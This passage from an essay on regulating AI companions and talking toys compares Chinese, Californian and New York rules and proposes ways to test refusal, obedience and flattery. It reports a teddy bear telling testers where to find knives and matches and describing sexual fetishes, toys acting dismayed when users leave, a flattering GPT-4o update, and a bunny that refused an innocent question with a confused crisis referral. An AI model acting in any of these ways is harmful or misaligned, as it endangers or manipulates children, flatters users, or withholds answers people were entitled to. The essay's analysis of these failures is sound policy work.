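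China also protects people according to age, and Chail was an adult of 19. In the law-review article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures for using too simple a test of vulnerability and want regulators to consider a user's mental state as well. This would suit a lonely, psychotic adult better than an age test, but the company would have to collect or infer highly sensitive information about every user.

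### The bear that answered and the bunny that refused

Talking toys have already failed in both directions, by answering what they should have refused and by refusing what they should have answered.

In November 2025 the American consumer group US PIRG published tests of several AI toys in its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy. It ran on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that had caused trouble that April after an update made it flatter users. Kumma kept a friendly tone throughout, even as it told the testers where to find knives and matches and, in longer conversations, discussed sexual fetishes in detail. US PIRG also found that some toys acted dismayed when the user said it was time to go.

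FoloToy took its toys off sale for a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access for breaking OpenAI's rules. Later that month, FoloToy put the bear back on sale, saying it had strengthened the safeguards. The quickest sanction came from a supplier enforcing a contract, without a regulator having to act first.

SB 243 was not yet in force, and it might not have helped much. It requires reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A bear that only explains a fetish does neither. China's rules would have fit better, because they forbid content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or might otherwise harm their physical or mental health.

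A year later, the BBC tested My Baby Bunny, a $100 toy recommended for children aged three and over. *AI Stuffy Says ‘I Can’t Help With Killing You’ Completely Unprompted* (Gach, 2026) reports that the bunny explained sensibly where babies come from, but declined to give "explicit sexual details" when the journalist asked for more. The journalist then asked what "sexual" meant. "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way," the bunny replied. "I can't help with killing you." It then recommended calling the emergency services.

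So the reply had some prompting, but nobody had mentioned killing. The toy may have misheard the question, or a safety filter may have reacted to the wrong thing. Either way, its answer was polite and resembled the crisis referral that American laws require. A regulator who checked only whether the bunny could produce such a referral would have passed the toy.

The BBC couldn't trace the bunny's maker, and even the shops selling it apparently didn't know where it came from. A fine has no effect if nobody can find the company that owes it. One shop advertises the toy as powered by ChatGPT. If that is true, OpenAI may be better able than a government to identify the maker.

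### Children learn from the toy and parents pay for it

A four-year-old is still learning what people are like, so she has much less experience than an adult to compare a companion's bad answer with. If her toy never objects when she shouts at it, and agrees that her brother deserved to be hit, she may take this as normal. Evidence that rudeness to machines spreads to people is thin, but it comes mostly from adults. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, reports that hardly anyone has studied how these toys affect young children's development.

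Spichak also mentions a small study in which AI toys struggled with pretend play. This matters for manners because children learn a lot about compromise from arguing over roles, such as who gets to be the dragon. A toy that always lets the child be the dragon pleases her but gives her no practice in compromising. The toy could instead say, "You were the dragon last time. Can I have a turn?"

Children also often ask for help with everyday misbehavior. A seven-year-old might ask her toy for a rhyme that will make a classmate cry, or for a good lie about a broken vase. The toy can refuse without lecturing her by saying, for example, "That would hurt his feelings. Shall we write a silly one about a hippo?" It should give the reason because a child may not know it yet.

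A toy has to satisfy the child's parents too, because they pay for it. *AI玩具带娃透视* (2026), a 新华网 report on Chinese families, quotes a five-year-old who loves his AI toy because it answers whatever he asks, and the father of a three-year-old who says an AI learning machine has saved the family a lot of effort. These are good reasons to buy a toy, but they give the manufacturer no incentive to make one that sometimes says no or tells a child to go and find their friends.

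BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,000 British parents surveyed worried that AI toys could replace real friendships. More than half would still let their children use the toys unsupervised. Only 46 per cent thought their child could tell an AI from a human, so a spoken reminder that the toy is a machine is more useful for children than for most adults.

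China lets parents receive safety alerts, see a summary of how their child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. This much control seems right for a toddler. But a fifteen-year-old who asks a companion about her sexuality has a much stronger claim to privacy, and a summary could reveal her question to a parent who would punish her.

### Which duties a regulator could test

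A general duty to obey would be easy to write, but it would be a bad idea. Kumma was obeying when it told testers where to find matches. Lawmakers would have to add exceptions for harmful orders and define which orders are harmful. A duty to obey one particular order, such as "stop", is much more practical because an inspector can test it. The inspector can tell a toy to stop a hundred times, in different words and in the middle of a story, and count how often it stops.

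A duty not to flatter is harder to test, because "excessively" has no agreed measure and damage to a user's friendships may take months to appear. A regulator could still test part of it, for example by counting how often a companion sides with both people in the two-sided quarrels that researchers already use. The regulator would have to choose a somewhat arbitrary acceptable failure rate, but companies would know what it was. China's required safety assessment covers training data, hours of use and the handling of crises, among other things, but it lists no measure of flattery.

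Regulators could also look at how a company trains its companion. If the company rewards the software for keeping people talking or for getting their approval, an inspector can find that in the company's records before any user's friendships suffer. This would be a natural way to enforce China's ban on making users' dependence a goal.

A duty to refuse certain things is the easiest to test, provided the list is short and specific. It might include sexual role-play with a child, instructions for suicide and help in finding weapons. But a few clean conversations prove little. Suppose a bear gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every hundred. The chance that it gives none in 100 test conversations is

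0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so it would pass more than a third of the time. The tester would need about 300 conversations to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Some of these should be long, since Kumma's worst answers came late.

The tester also needs a second list of innocent questions that the toy should answer, such as where babies come from and what "sexual" means. Without it, a manufacturer could pass the test with a toy that refuses every question. Kumma would have failed the first list and My Baby Bunny the second.

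No list can settle whether it is wrong to fetch the forty pounds, because that depends on what the mother agreed to. A regulator could not judge every household request in advance, but it could test whether a robot says plainly that it is refusing, or checks with the owner of the bag when it is unsure.

### The objection from loneliness

Rules like these may deprive people who have little else of something valuable. The title of TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* quotes a therapist commenting on the Chinese restrictions. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it what to wear and thanks it, which seems to harm no one.

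A psychologist quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots amid emotional dependency* (2026) says that children and older adults become attached to AI because it is always available, endlessly patient and "unfailingly compliant". These qualities worry regulators, but they also make a companion useful to an older person whose daughter is too tired to be endlessly patient at three in the morning.

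The Chinese rules may also serve interests other than the user's. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026) cites reports that the falling birth rate is one of the government's main motives, since people in love with chatbots may not marry. Wanting more births is a poor reason to take away a widow's companion.

The objection is strongest against bans and sudden withdrawals. When companies removed user-made companions in July, people who had spent months talking to one could lose it even if it had done them no harm. The Measures require advance notice before a service closes, which helps a little. Regulators could do more by giving companies time to fix a companion, so that removing it isn't the easiest way to comply.

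This argument is much weaker against a rule on flattery, because a robot can be patient without agreeing. Joan's robot can listen to her at three in the morning without telling her that her daughter is in the wrong. Flattery can make people less willing to repair a quarrel, so someone with only one relative left has more to lose from it than most people do.

Reminders that a companion is a machine are a small nuisance to most users, but they can be unkind. New York's law requires one every three hours, which may upset a woman with dementia who takes comfort in a talking doll. A carer who knows her could reasonably reduce the reminders, if the law allowed it.
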